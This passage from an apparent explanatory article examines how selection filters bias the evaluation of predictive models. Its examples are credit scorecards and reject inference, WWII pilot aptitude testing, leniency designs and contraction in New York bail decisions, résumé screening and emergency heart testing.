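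The lender in the basic loop always follows its scorecard, and the scorecard's inputs are all on file, so outcomes are missing at random. Kozodoi and colleagues added hidden information by giving applicants a third informative input that the scorecard never received. In each round they overrode a share of the scorecard's decisions based on this input, and they varied the share from none to all. The accepted-only estimate of the bad rate was badly wrong at every share, and on average it was 21 percentage points too low.

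That is close to the 20 points in the basic loop, so a large error does not require hidden information. But the simulation is a weak test of how much harm hidden information can do, because the average value of the hidden input differed between good and bad risks by only 0.5, compared with 2 and 1 for the inputs the scorecard had. A loan officer who overrides the scorecard because of a court judgment may know something much more informative than that hidden input.

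There is little reason to expect the same 20-point error at a real bank. The German bank in *The price of a weak shadow variable* accepted 41% of its applicants, compared with 15% in the simulation. Kozodoi and colleagues also chose how much good and bad risks overlap, by drawing the spread of each cluster at random from a fixed range. Every simulated batch comes from the same distribution, so there is no population drift, and the lender learns each outcome before the next batch arrives. A real lender waits months or years, during which a recession or a competitor's offer may change who applies. On the real loans that Kozodoi and colleagues studied, the error in the bad rate was much smaller.

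### A hospital simulation with the opposite error

Invented inputs are one of the easier weaknesses of a simulation to fix. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) used real patient records from a database of more than 200,000 admissions to American intensive care units, and simulated only the outcomes and the decisions about whom to test. They trained a model on patients from one hospital and estimated its error there and at three others with different mixes of age and ethnicity.

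In this simulation, older patients are at higher risk. Ulichney and Coston measured performance by mean absolute error, the average distance between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). As they strengthened the filter, older patients became less likely to have an observed outcome, but the total number of observed outcomes stayed about the same. Any growth in the error therefore came from which patients were missing outcomes rather than how many were.

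One of the methods tested adjusted for differences between the hospitals' patients but ignored the missing outcomes. It overstated the model's error at every hospital, and by more as the filter grew stronger. The bias in the lending simulation went the other way, making the lender's bad rate look far lower than it was.

This can happen when the missing cases are easy to predict, as in the earlier variation where 95% of the high-risk band defaulted. If a model's predicted probability p for a patient is correct, the expected absolute error is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 at a risk of 50% and 0.18 at a risk of 10% or 90%. So older patients can be both more likely to fall ill and easier to predict.

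Testing in the main simulation depended only on recorded facts about the patient. In separate runs, Ulichney and Coston added an unrecorded variable that influenced both testing and outcome. Every method they tried, including their own correction, became more biased as that variable's influence grew. This kind of failure can occur without poor model fitting. In their simulation of selective heart testing, Schubert and colleagues calculated the ideal risk scores for tested patients directly from the known probabilities instead of fitting models.

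### When the incumbent chose the test cases

A lender deciding whether to replace its scorecard cares more about the difference in AUC between the old and new models than about either model's exact AUC. As the three-band example showed, testing both models on the same accepted applicants does not cancel out the filter's effects. To isolate the reason, Hand and Adams invented two equally good scorecards, so any measured difference between them must come from the filter.

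In this setup, higher scores mean safer applicants, and both scorecards produce the same bell-shaped distributions of scores, one for good risks and one for bad. The bank accepts everyone whose incumbent score is above a cutoff. No accepted applicant therefore has an incumbent score below the cutoff, but some have challenger scores below it because their incumbent scores were high enough to get them loans.

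How much of the challenger's range survives depends on how closely the scores agree. Suppose the bad risks' scores center on zero with a standard deviation of 1. Let t be the cutoff and ρ the correlation between the two scores within each class. Among accepted bad risks, the challenger's scores then have the density

φ(s) × Φ((ρs − t) / √(1 − ρ²)) / Φ(−t),

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the area under it to the left of x. The first term is the challenger's original distribution. The second is the chance that someone with challenger score s had an incumbent score above the cutoff, and the division makes the total equal 1. If the scores are unrelated (ρ = 0), the last two terms cancel and the filter leaves the challenger's distribution untouched. As ρ approaches 1, the second term turns into a sharp step at the cutoff, and the challenger loses the same range as the incumbent.

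Hand's earlier example of normally distributed scores, with its cutoff at zero, fits this setup. Adding equally good challengers to it gives these results:

| Scorecard | AUC, all applicants | AUC, accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Challenger, correlation 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Challenger, correlation 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Challenger, correlation 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The filter inflates a challenger's lead most when the challenger differs most from the existing model. Lenders are often most excited about models built on new kinds of data, and such a model can show a lead of 0.07 or more without being any better. A stricter cutoff increases this false lead. If the bank accepts only scores above 0.5, the false lead grows from 0.01 to 0.02 at a correlation of 0.8, and from 0.07 to 0.09 at a correlation of 0.2.

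In the slides from their 2011 talk, Hand and Adams report larger false leads. In the setting they consider most typical of application scorecards, the lead rises with the cutoff, from 0.07 to 0.21 at a correlation of 0.2 and from 0.02 to 0.06 at a correlation of 0.8. These sizes are doubtful because the score distributions specified in the slides would give a population AUC of 0.94, not the listed 0.76, and smaller leads than those listed. The direction of the effect follows from the formulas, so it isn't in doubt, and Hand and Adams also found it with two other measures of separation.

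### The same bias in real loans

Hand and Adams then looked for the effect in about 42,000 personal loans that a large British bank had made between 1994 and 1997. They found clear signs of population drift, so they shuffled the loans into random order to keep the drift from interfering. Using 20,000 loans, they built an "old" logistic regression with 6 inputs and a "new" one with 15. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.37. They used the other 22,000 loans as test cases.

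On all the test cases, the old model was slightly better, with an AUC of 0.681 against 0.676 for the new one. Hand and Adams then kept only the 80% of applicants that the old model scored best, as if it had been used to decide whom to accept. On those applicants the ranking reversed, with an AUC of 0.661 for the new model and 0.633 for the old.

The paper describes this simulation as an illustration rather than a realistic exercise in building scorecards, and it describes the effect as small. The illustration may also be incomplete, because all the loans had known outcomes. The bank had presumably approved them already, so even the "full" test set had been filtered.

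Lenders face this choice on a large scale in the American mortgage market. Fannie Mae, one of two government-sponsored companies that buy most ordinary mortgages from lenders, long relied on an older credit score, Classic FICO. Lenders can now use a competitor, VantageScore 4.0, instead. Bolivar (2026) reports in *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore* that 37% of the applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting system in September 2026 included VantageScore 4.0.

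FICO, which makes the older score, has a stake in the comparison, but its white paper contains a useful experiment. Fannie Mae's public loan records include almost no one with a Classic FICO score below 620, the usual cutoff for approval. FICO compared Classic FICO with its successor, FICO Score 10 T, on its own sample of mortgages opened between April 2016 and April 2017, which included lower scores. It then reweighted the sample to match Fannie Mae's records and compared the two scores again.

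FICO used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap, across all score thresholds, between the share of defaulters and the share of other borrowers who score below the threshold. The new score's statistic was 9.7% higher than the old score's in the original sample and 18.8% higher after reweighting. Imitating the cutoff therefore nearly doubled the new score's lead, even though the two scores come from the same company and have much in common.

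FICO uses this result to argue that VantageScore's small measured advantage over Classic FICO may not be real. The argument is reasonable, but it also applies to FICO's own Score 10 T. In the white paper, FICO advertises that Score 10 T identifies 18% more defaulters than Classic FICO among the riskiest tenth of borrowers, a figure that comes from the reweighted sample. Even the original sample contained only approved mortgages, so the 9.7% lead may be inflated as well.

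### Deciding whether to replace a model

Because this bias favors the challenger, a loss on accepted cases is stronger evidence than a win. A challenger that loses to the incumbent on cases the incumbent accepted is probably worse, since it lost despite an advantage. If it wins narrowly, the lender has learned very little. Hand and Adams recommend caution in replacing the incumbent, because a new scorecard means paying for software and retraining staff.

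How large a lead the lender should take seriously depends mainly on how strict the cutoff was and how similar the two scores are. The lender can check both without any more outcomes. It has the rejects' inputs on file, so it can usually calculate both scores for every applicant and see how closely they agree. A lead of 0.05 in AUC could come entirely from the filter if the scores barely agree, but it is hard to explain by the filter alone if they agree closely, at least under the assumptions of the table above.

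FICO's *Truncation Bias in Score Validations* lists another option, which is to put the challenger at the same disadvantage as the incumbent. If the incumbent's cutoff excluded 30% of applicants, the lender finds the challenger score that would also exclude 30% and drops any accepted applicants below it before comparing the two models. In Hand and Adams's setup, two equally good scorecards would then look equal. However, the remaining cases, which pass both models' cutoffs, represent the full population even less well than the accepted applicants did. The comparison is fairer, but each model's AUC is a poor guide to how it would perform on all applicants.

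The lender can also avoid the incumbent's handicap by comparing two new scorecards, neither of which made the past decisions. This comparison is still not entirely fair because, as FICO points out, the candidate that more closely resembles the old scorecard will lose more of its range and may look worse for that reason alone.

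## Tests against groups admitted without the filter

Simulations give exact errors, but only for invented populations. To measure the error among real people, an institution has to accept some of them without applying its filter and record their outcomes. Analysts call this sample a random holdout because its outcomes represent the full population. These samples are rare because an institution that creates one must accept people it expects to fail.

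### Pilot trainees with every level of test score

In January 1942 the US Army Air Forces began choosing aircrew by aptitude test. Applicants first took a qualifying exam, which at different times ruled out between a quarter and a half. Those who passed took a longer battery of written and coordination tests, from which psychologists calculated a pilot score from 1 to 9. Late in the war, the minimum scores on this battery ruled out another 70% or so. The psychologists therefore had training results only for men the tests had favored.

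The psychologist Robert Thorndike describes the experiment that filled this gap in a chapter of *The Classification Program*, edited by DuBois (1947). In the late summer and fall of 1943, examining boards recruited men aged 18 to 27 who agreed to skip a preliminary college course and start flight training sooner. The boards had to accept any of these men who passed the physical and had no criminal record, however badly he did on the qualifying exam. The recruits later took the full battery like everyone else, but the Army left the scores off their service records so that the flying schools would not know them.

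The boards recruited 1,311 men, 42% of whom had scored below the passing mark on the qualifying exam. Only 20% of the whole group graduated as pilots. Thorndike found a biserial correlation of 0.64 between the pilot score and graduation. This measure treats passing and failing as two sides of a cutoff on a continuous, normally distributed ability.

Carretta and Ree (2000), in *Pilot Selection Methods*, report an analysis from Thorndike's 1949 book in which he applied the filter afterwards to 1,036 men admitted without regard to their scores. Only 136 of them would have met the strict standards in force at the end of the war. The correlation between pilot score and success was 0.64 in the whole group but 0.18 among those 136. If the scores of graduates and failures follow bell curves, these correlations correspond to AUCs of roughly 0.81 and 0.58. A psychologist with data on only the 136 would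 have concluded that the score was barely better than guessing.

Selection on the score itself accounts for much of this drop. Let r be the correlation in the whole group, and let u be the standard deviation of the score among the selected men divided by its standard deviation among all of them. The correlation among the selected men should then be

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

Taking the top 13% of a bell curve gives a u of about 0.43, so a correlation of 0.64 would fall to 0.34. The rest of the fall may be chance, since a correlation measured on 136 men has a standard error of about 0.1. An analyst who had only those men and ran the formula backwards would estimate a correlation of 0.39 for the whole group, far below 0.64.

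The correlations between success and the five tests behind the pilot score also fell, by 0.29 on average. The correlation for one psychomotor test, a test of physical coordination, went from 0.40 to −0.03, so the filtered data alone would have given the Air Forces good reason to drop a useful test. Dawes described the same kind of reversal among admitted students. Selecting men on a combined score removes most of the part of each test's relationship with success that the score accounts for. Taking the top 13% removes about 82% of the pilot score's variance. If the psychomotor test had a correlation of 0.8 with the pilot score, what remained of the test's relationship with success, before rescaling, would be 0.40 − 0.8 × 0.64 × 0.82, or −0.02.

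Thorndike's chapter also shows the effect of a milder filter, the qualifying exam, which 58% of the group passed. A test of rudder control had a correlation of 0.40 with success in early training, both among all the men and among those who passed the exam. For a test of general information, the correlation was 0.46 among all the men but 0.35 among those who passed. The information test was more strongly correlated with the exam (0.63) than the rudder test was (0.22). Hand and Adams later found the same pattern in credit scoring, where filtering lowered the measured performance of scores most when they resembled the filter.

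The cohort also provided outcomes that the ordinary program could not have recorded. Sixteen men with pilot scores of only 2 or 3 graduated, while 15 men with scores of 8 or 9 failed. One officer spent about three months visiting the schools to find out why.

*Correction for Range Restriction* (Carretta and Ree, 2021) describes a similar but larger exercise, in which Held and Foley (1994) used the enlistment test scores of 147,288 US Navy recruits. As they narrowed the selection from everyone to the top tenth, the correlation between aptitude scores and later performance fell steadily.

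Carretta and Ree also discuss an objection by the psychologist Diane Damos, who argued in 1996 that airlines never test a completely unscreened population, so the correlation among screened candidates is the right one to report. She has a point about airlines. If an airline tests only experienced pilots, it needs to know how the test performs on experienced pilots. But the Air Forces used their tests to choose among everyone who applied, and for that purpose 0.64 is the relevant figure. (The 1943 recruits were volunteers who had passed a physical, so they were not a perfect sample of applicants either, but the boards did not select them on test scores.)

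### Loans granted without a score

The best modern evidence comes from Spanish micro-loans made by Monedo, then called Kreditech. In *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) analyzed 59,593 applications, each with about 2,400 inputs. The company had approved 1,967 of them without scoring the applicants. A loan counts as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row.

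| Group | Applications | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 39,579 | 39% |
| Rejects | 18,047 | Unknown |
| Random holdout | 1,967 | 66% |

These figures are not quite consistent. The counts suggest that the company accepted 69% of the applicants it scored. If 39% of those went bad, the bad rate in the full population would be 58% even if every reject had defaulted, yet it was 66% in the random holdout. The file may contain only some of the rejects. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, the later paper on the same loans, Kozodoi and colleagues give Monedo's historical acceptance rate as 20% to 40%. With a 30% acceptance rate, about 78% of rejects would have to go bad to match the holdout, which is plausible. Alternatively, the holdout may have come from a riskier stream of applicants than the rest of the file, perhaps because it came from a different period. In that case, some of the differences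 between accepts and holdout would not be due to the filter.

In the 2019 paper, Kozodoi and colleagues tested an XGB model trained only on accepted applicants, first by cross-validation on that group and then on the random holdout. They measured precision as the share who repaid among the 30% of applicants the model ranked safest.

| Measure | Accepts | Random holdout | Effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
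| AUC | 0.730 | 0.801 | Looks worse |
| Brier score | 0.183 | 0.209 | Looks better |
| Good loans in the safest-ranked 30% | 84.4% | 79.4% | Looks better |

All three errors are in the same direction as in the three-band example, where the filter removed the pairs of borrowers that were easiest to rank and left a safer group. They are also too large to be due to chance. With 1,967 loans, of which about 1,300 were bad, the standard error of one AUC is about 0.01, so the gap of 0.07 is about seven standard errors.

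A lender that relied on the accepts would expect 15.6% of its safest-ranked loans to go bad, but 20.6% would. Part of that gap arises because the safest 30% of accepts are a more select group than the safest 30% of all applicants, as in the simulated acceptance loop.

The Brier scores in the table understate how much worse the model's probabilities are in the holdout. Predicting each group's average bad rate would score 0.238 on the accepts and 0.224 on the holdout. The model improves on this by 23% among accepts but by only 7% in the holdout, although it ranks the holdout applicants better. Good ranking with a poor Brier score usually means that the probabilities are badly calibrated, and a model trained on a group with 39% bad loans could easily underestimate risk in a group with 66%. But the size of this problem depends on how the analyst builds the model. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*,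 another XGB model trained only on accepts scored 0.182 on the same holdout, a 19% improvement over the same baseline.

The AUC results on the company's own loans contradict the later paper's general statement that evaluation on accepts overestimates performance. The paper's accepted-only estimate of AUC was off by 0.12. The published error has no sign, but the holdout AUC was about 0.80, so the estimate must have been near either 0.68 or 0.92, and 0.92 is hard to believe because the 2019 estimate was 0.73. The bad rate among accepts does fit the statement. The accepted-only estimate was off by 3.6 percentage points, and Kozodoi and colleagues describe such estimates as too optimistic. That error is serious for a lender, but it is less than a fifth of the 20-point error in their simulation.

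### Choosing a model by its results on accepts

A biased metric can still identify the best model if the bias is the same for every candidate. The 2019 paper tested whether this holds in the micro-loan data. It trained XGB models with many different settings, calculated the AUC of each on accepts and on the random holdout, and compared the two rankings. The rank correlation was 0.013, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. For a separate set of 28 models, which differed in how they used the rejects in training, it was −0.001.

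Taken at face value, these numbers mean that choosing a model by its AUC on accepts was no better than choosing at random. But the correlation could also be near zero because the candidates were almost equally good. Models with different settings of the same algorithm often differ by a few thousandths of AUC, and a holdout of 1,967 people is too small to rank them reliably. If half the variation in the holdout AUCs were noise, even a perfect measure of quality would correlate with them at only about 0.7. With 28 models, the estimated correlation also has a standard error of about 0.19, so the data are compatible with a true value of 0.3.

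There is modest evidence that the result is not just noise. A different measure, which the researchers designed to use the rejects' inputs, had a correlation of 0.41 with the same holdout ranking of the same 28 models. If that ranking were pure noise, nothing should predict it. However, 0.41 is only about two standard errors from zero, and the researchers were testing their own measure.

The stronger evidence comes from models that clearly differed in quality. Kozodoi and colleagues compared seven ways of treating rejects in training, five of which appear here. Shallow self-learning uses a simple model to label only the rejects the model is most confident about. Voting labels a reject only if several models agree. Parceling labels rejects at random, in proportion to the default rate expected at their level of risk.

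| Treatment of rejects in training | AUC, accepts | AUC, holdout | Good loans in safest 30%, accepts | Good loans in safest 30%, holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow self-learning | 0.736 | 0.807 | 84.9% | 80.0% |
| Label every reject as bad | 0.733 | 0.680 | 84.7% | 72.5% |
| Ignore rejects | 0.730 | 0.801 | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| Voting | 0.729 | 0.717 | 84.3% | 75.1% |
| Parceling | 0.728 | 0.804 | 84.3% | 78.5% |

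Labeling every reject as bad ranked second of the seven methods on accepts and last on the holdout. Its holdout AUC was 0.12 below that of the model that ignored rejects, a gap about twelve times the standard error of a single AUC. Parceling ranked last on accepts and third on the holdout. The seven methods' AUCs differed by less than 0.01 on accepts and by almost 0.13 on the holdout.

So these candidates scored similarly only on the accepts, because they differed in what they had learned about rejects. More accepts would not have helped, since the standard error of the AUC is already about 0.003 with 39,579 of them.

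A lender that adopted this model in place of the one that ignored rejects would make about 680 more bad loans in every 10,000 it approved. Even without a holdout, the lender would have had reason to doubt the model, because it makes the extreme assumption that no rejected applicant would have repaid. Shallow self-learning performed best both on accepts and on the holdout, so evaluating on accepts alone did pick the right winner. But a lender with no holdout could not have known that the winner would perform well on unfiltered applicants and the runner-up would not.

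Some of the smaller differences in these papers are less certain than their statistical tests make them appear. The 2019 paper scored each method on 50 random resamples of the holdout for each of four versions of the model, then tested the 200 results for significance. Shallow self-learning was significantly better than ordinary self-learning, with AUCs of 0.8070 and 0.8063. Resampling the same 1,967 people more often makes such a test more sensitive without adding any new borrowers. The later paper reports standard errors of about 0.001 for AUCs averaged over 100 resampled results. Multiplying by the square root of 100 gives about 0.01, the uncertainty from having only one holdout of this size.

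### Studies that found smaller effects

Several studies have concluded that leaving out the rejects does limited harm. Most of them tested whether a model trained on accepts alone is worse than one that also learns from rejects, not how leaving out the rejects affects evaluation.

Banasik, Crook and Thomas (2003), in *Sample selection bias in credit scoring models*, found only a small difference in classification accuracy between a model trained on accepted applicants and one trained on a sample of all applicants. Banasik and Crook (2007), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation, and Sample Selection*, used data from a lender that had accepted virtually everyone who applied, which lets researchers impose their own filter and still know the outcome of everyone it removes. Banasik and Crook tested two corrections for training, separately and together. One gives more weight to accepted applicants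 who resemble rejected ones, and the other models the accept-or-reject decision alongside the outcome.

Verstraeten and Van den Poel (2005), in *The Impact of Sample Bias on Consumer Credit Scoring Performance and Profitability*, studied a mail-order company that sold goods on short-term credit and accepted 86.8% of orders. They compared models built with and without the rejected orders, separating the effect on the model's estimates from the effect on the choice of inputs. Including the rejected orders had a statistically significant but limited total effect on performance and profit. Because the company had kept its old scores, they could also simulate a stricter policy that accepted only the best 70% of orders.

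A credit bureau can sometimes supply repayment outcomes that a single lender lacks, because it also receives records of the loans that rejected applicants get elsewhere. In *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models*, Barakova, Glennon and Palvia used a nationally representative sample of bureau records to examine the industry practice of substituting these repayment records for the missing outcomes. They found that ignoring rejected applicants significantly affected forecast accuracy. A model's forecasts can be inaccurate even when it ranks people well, because ranking does not depend on calibration.

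Reject-inference methods have done only modestly well when tested on a random holdout. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi and colleagues compared nine of them on micro-loans, ranking each by its results on four metrics. Only four had a better average rank than ignoring the rejects, and three of those were barely better. The fourth was the researchers' own method, which builds on shallow self-learning. It raised the AUC from 0.798 to 0.817 and cut the bad rate among accepts from 23.9% to 22.1%. The method discards the rejects who look most and least like accepts, uses logistic regression to label some of the remainder, and trains XGB on the enlarged data. Labeling every reject as bad again came last. In the researchers' simulation, where only 30% of applicants were good risks, their method helped only when the lender accepted fewer than about a fifth of applicants.

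Comparing the best improvement in training with the error of accepted-only evaluation on the same loans shows why the questions of how to train a model and how to evaluate it need separate answers.

| Metric | Error of accepted-only evaluation | Gain from the best training method |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.123 | 0.018 |
| Partial AUC | 0.098 | 0.016 |
| Brier score | 0.031 | 0.006 |
| Bad rate among accepts | 0.036 | 0.018 |

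The right-hand column understates the filter's harm to training, because nobody can train an ideal model on the true outcomes of Monedo's rejects. Even so, the error in AUC is almost seven times the gain, and Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that better evaluation is the more promising way to improve practice. A study that finds little harm to training is therefore weak evidence about the harm to evaluation. For example, Banasik, Crook and Thomas found little difference between the models they compared, yet *Fighting Sampling Bias* cites their study for its claim that evaluation on accepts overestimates performance.

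### Why the results differ

Even among findings about evaluation, the error should vary a lot from one lender to another. The simplest reason is the acceptance rate. For any metric that averages over people, such as the default rate or the Brier score, the value in the full population is

a × (value among accepts) + (1 − a) × (value among rejects),

where a is the share accepted. The error of accepted-only evaluation is therefore the difference between rejects and accepts multiplied by 1 − a. Suppose a model's Brier score is 0.10 worse on rejects than on accepts. At the mail-order company, which accepted 86.8% of orders, the error would be only 0.013. At a lender that accepts 30%, it would be 0.07. The same logic applies to training, and Kozodoi and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Crook and Banasik in which the gains from reweighting the training data shrank as the acceptance rate rose.

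A high acceptance rate does less to keep the AUC estimate accurate, because AUC compares defaulters with repayers and a good filter rejects a larger share of the defaulters. Suppose a company accepts 868 of 1,000 orders, of which 26 default, and rejects 132, of which another 26 would have defaulted. The accepted data omit only 13% of the orders but half of the defaulters, and they contain only 44% of the defaulter-repayer pairs used to compute the full-population AUC. The company could estimate its default rate fairly well from accepted orders and still be badly wrong about its AUC.

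The choice of metric can also reverse the apparent conclusion, as in the three-band example. Banasik, Crook and Thomas measured classification accuracy, which tends to be higher in a safe group, while the micro-loan comparison used AUC, which was lower among accepted applicants.

Another difference is the number of inputs. The 2019 paper observes that most earlier studies used few inputs and tested linear models or support vector machines, while Monedo had about 2,400 inputs and a flexible model. A linear scorecard with a dozen inputs has fewer ways to misjudge rejects than XGB with thousands. Kozodoi and colleagues checked this by repeating their experiments on smaller and smaller sets of inputs. Their corrections to training and evaluation helped at every size, but helped more with more inputs. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the lender and its applicants stayed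 the same throughout.

Hidden information seems to explain less of the disagreement than expected. Monedo approved loans through a fully automated process, so its staff had little opportunity to act on facts missing from the file, and Kozodoi and colleagues judge that its outcomes were closer to missing at random. The errors were still large, as they were in the simulation without overrides. Thorndike's comparison also involved no hidden information, because he filtered on recorded test scores. The two clearest real tests therefore measure what happens when a known rule removes part of the population. They don't show how much larger the errors become when loan officers, judges or doctors base decisions on things they never write down.

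## Using differences between strict and lenient decision-makers

A court can't easily release defendants by lottery, but it may already have something close to a random holdout. Courts often assign cases to whichever judge is on duty, and some judges release more defendants than others. A lenient judge therefore releases some defendants whom a stricter judge would have detained, and the court then learns whether they return for trial.

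Economists call a study that uses such differences a leniency design. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a manual for researchers, requires that decision-makers be assigned at random and that the assignment affect outcomes only through the decision. The decision-makers must also differ in how lenient they are. Law360's *Study Shows NYC Judges Who Are More Likely To Incarcerate* describes an analysis of more than 48,000 New York City cases from 2020 to 2022. After controlling for 16 factors, the researchers found that defendants were substantially more likely to be detained if their case came before any of 14 particular judges.

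Leniency designs are useful because the differences between judges can expose hidden information, which the flight-school and micro-loan tests could not do.

### What a lenient judge reveals

Suppose a court randomly assigns 100 defendants to each of two judges.

| Judge | Detained | Released | Released and failed to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10 | 90 | 18 |
| Strict | 30 | 70 | 12 |

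The two groups of 100 should differ only by chance. The lenient judge released 20 more people and had six more failures. If the lenient judge would also have released everyone the strict judge did, the 20 extra people failed at a rate of 30%, compared with 17% among the strict judge's releases. The court learns how often these borderline defendants fail, although it can't tell which of the lenient judge's 90 releases they are.

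An analyst can compare this 30% with a model's predictions. Suppose the predicted probabilities add up to 16 failures for the lenient judge's releases and 12 for the strict judge's. The model then predicts four failures among the 20 extra people, a rate of 20%, but there were six. One likely explanation is that the strict judge detained them because of something missing from the model's inputs.

### Contraction on a caseload of 100

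*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method called contraction, which compares a model with human decision-makers without guessing any missing outcomes. In the example, it compares the model with the strict judge as follows:

1. Take the lenient judge's 100 defendants and set aside the 10 whom the judge detained.
2. Rank the other 90 by the model's predicted risk.
3. Remove the riskiest 20, so that 70 remain, the same number as the strict judge released.
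4. Count the failures among those 70 and divide by the full caseload of 100.

If nine of the 20 people removed had failed to return, nine of the original 18 failures remain. Failures under the model are therefore 9% of the caseload, compared with 12% under the strict judge. The comparison is valid even if both judges noticed things that are missing from the model's data, because it uses only outcomes that the court observed.

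Contraction can only shrink the group that the lenient judge released. To test the model at a release rate of 95%, the analyst would have to add five of the 10 defendants the judge detained, whose outcomes nobody knows. The method therefore covers release rates only up to 90% in this court. Similarly, a lender cannot use it to test a challenger model that would approve a larger share of applicants than the lender's most generous loan officer.

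Even at release rates below 90%, contraction tests the model in combination with the lenient judge, because the judge's 10 detentions stand. Suppose the model would have placed four of those 10 among the safest 70 if it had ranked all 100 defendants. Used alone, it would release these four and detain four others from the group of 70, one of whom had failed. It would then have eight known failures and up to four unknown ones, so its failure rate would be between 8% and 12%. At 12%, it would only match the strict judge.

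Small caseloads are another problem. With 100 cases per judge, the difference between nine and twelve failures has a standard error of about 4.3 failures, so the model's lead could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 cases per judge, a three-percentage-point difference would have a standard error of about 0.6 points.

Luck can also affect the choice of the most lenient judge. If 50 equally strict judges each hear 100 cases and release 80% of defendants on average, the highest release rate among them will typically be about 89%. The judge with that rate probably drew an unusually safe group, and a model tested on that group will look better than it is. An analyst can avoid this by using one set of cases to identify lenient judges and another to run the comparison. For regression studies, *Leniency Designs* similarly recommends an estimator called UJIVE, which removes the bias from measuring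 a judge's leniency on the same cases whose outcomes are under study.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested contraction on simulated decisions, for which they knew every outcome, and on records from criminal justice, health care and insurance. In the simulations, contraction's estimates were closer to the truth than those based on released cases alone or on guessed outcomes. The estimates were less accurate when the most lenient decision-maker had fewer cases, accepted a smaller share of them, or disagreed more often with the model.

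### The New York bail study

The best-known application is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and three colleagues. They studied about 758,000 defendants who came before New York City judges after arrests between 2008 and 2013. State law required the judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. The judges released about 74% of the defendants, and about 15% of those released missed a court date.

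The researchers trained a model made of many decision trees on age, current charges and criminal record. Some of their results required no guesses about detained defendants. For example, judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and 56% of those released failed to appear in court.

The study's two best-known figures are larger and come from a simulation that ranked defendants by the model's predictions. This ranking reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or reduced detention by up to 41.9% without more failures to appear. (The paper often uses "crime" as shorthand for its outcomes, but its main outcome is failure to appear.) The simulation released some people whom the judges had detained, so the researchers had to estimate those people's outcomes from released defendants with similar recorded characteristics. If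 the judges had detained people for good reasons missing from the file, the simulated gains are too large.

Contraction provided a check that did not depend on those guesses. The researchers compared judges who worked in the same borough, at the same time of year and on the same day of the week, and sorted them into five groups by leniency. They then took the people released by the most lenient group and simulated detaining more of them, starting with those the model ranked riskiest. The additional people detained by stricter judges came from across the whole range of predicted risk, instead of from the riskiest down. If these judges had followed the model's ranking, they could have prevented as many failures with about half the additional detentions, or about three-quarters more failures with the same number of additional detentions.

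The researchers also compared defendants who had the same predicted risk but came before judges of different leniency. If strict judges were good at spotting danger that the model missed, the people they released should have failed less often than those released by lenient judges. The researchers found no sign of a large difference. This is reassuring about the model's predictions for borderline defendants, but not about its predictions for people whom even the lenient judges detained.

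Contraction can show that a model would have prevented more failures, but not that the judges predicted badly. A judge may accurately estimate that a young mother is likely to miss court and still release her because detention would hurt her children. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) therefore studied New York's judges again and tried to separate mistaken predictions from preferences such as leniency toward young defendants, while allowing for information that only the judge had. In related work, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the city's judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This finding is more modest than the 2018 paper's headline numbers, but it relies less on assumptions about what judges want or know.

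The 2018 simulation also reflects older bail rules. Since January 2020, New York has barred judges from setting money bail for most misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies, which has changed both the filter and the group of people detained.

### Résumé screeners and hidden quality

Employers see how an applicant does in an interview only if someone grants one. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) analyzed 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. The company interviewed about 5.5% of the applicants and hired about a tenth of those it interviewed. It assigned applicants randomly to screeners, who decided whom to interview from the online applications, without meeting the applicants.

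Li and colleagues measured the leniency of each applicant's screener by how often that screener granted interviews to other applicants. Screeners at the 75th percentile of leniency granted 50% more interviews than those at the 25th, after adjusting for the type, level and location of the job. Leniency was unrelated to the applicants' recorded characteristics, as expected if screeners were assigned at random.

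The researchers wanted to know whether screeners recognized quality that the data did not capture. For example, if screeners interviewed only five of 50 theater majors, and those five were better than the rest in some unrecorded way, a model trained on their outcomes would overestimate theater majors in general.

If screeners could spot hidden quality, the strict ones should have had better interviewees, because they set a higher bar. But strict screeners' interviewees were no more likely to be hired than lenient screeners' and, if anything, slightly less likely. The pattern was similar with and without adjustment for the applicants' characteristics. Li and colleagues conclude that the screeners were probably not selecting on hidden quality.

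This evidence covers only applicants whom lenient screeners would interview and strict ones would not. If strict screeners interviewed 4% of applicants and lenient ones 6%, the comparison would cover the extra 2% but not the 94% whom both would reject. Li and colleagues also used weighting to estimate that the company would hire 32% of the applicants chosen by a standard model, compared with 10% of those chosen by screeners. The company had not interviewed most of the applicants the model chose, so this estimate depends on there being no hidden information, even about applicants who were far from borderline.

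In their last test, the researchers looked at applicants who got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient screener. Those with high model scores were more likely to be hired than those with low scores. The company could therefore have hired more of its interviewees by following the model when a screener was undecided.

Being hired is also an imperfect measure of an applicant's quality, because managers decide whom to hire and may share the screeners' prejudices. Li and colleagues had job performance ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in their training data, too few to build a good model of performance.

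### Emergency shifts that test more patients

In emergency medicine, the decision-maker can be a whole shift. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, trained an algorithm to predict heart attacks and looked for patients whose predicted risk did not match the doctors' testing decisions. They found that doctors tested predictably low-risk patients without benefit and left predictably high-risk patients untested, some of whom later had serious heart problems or died.

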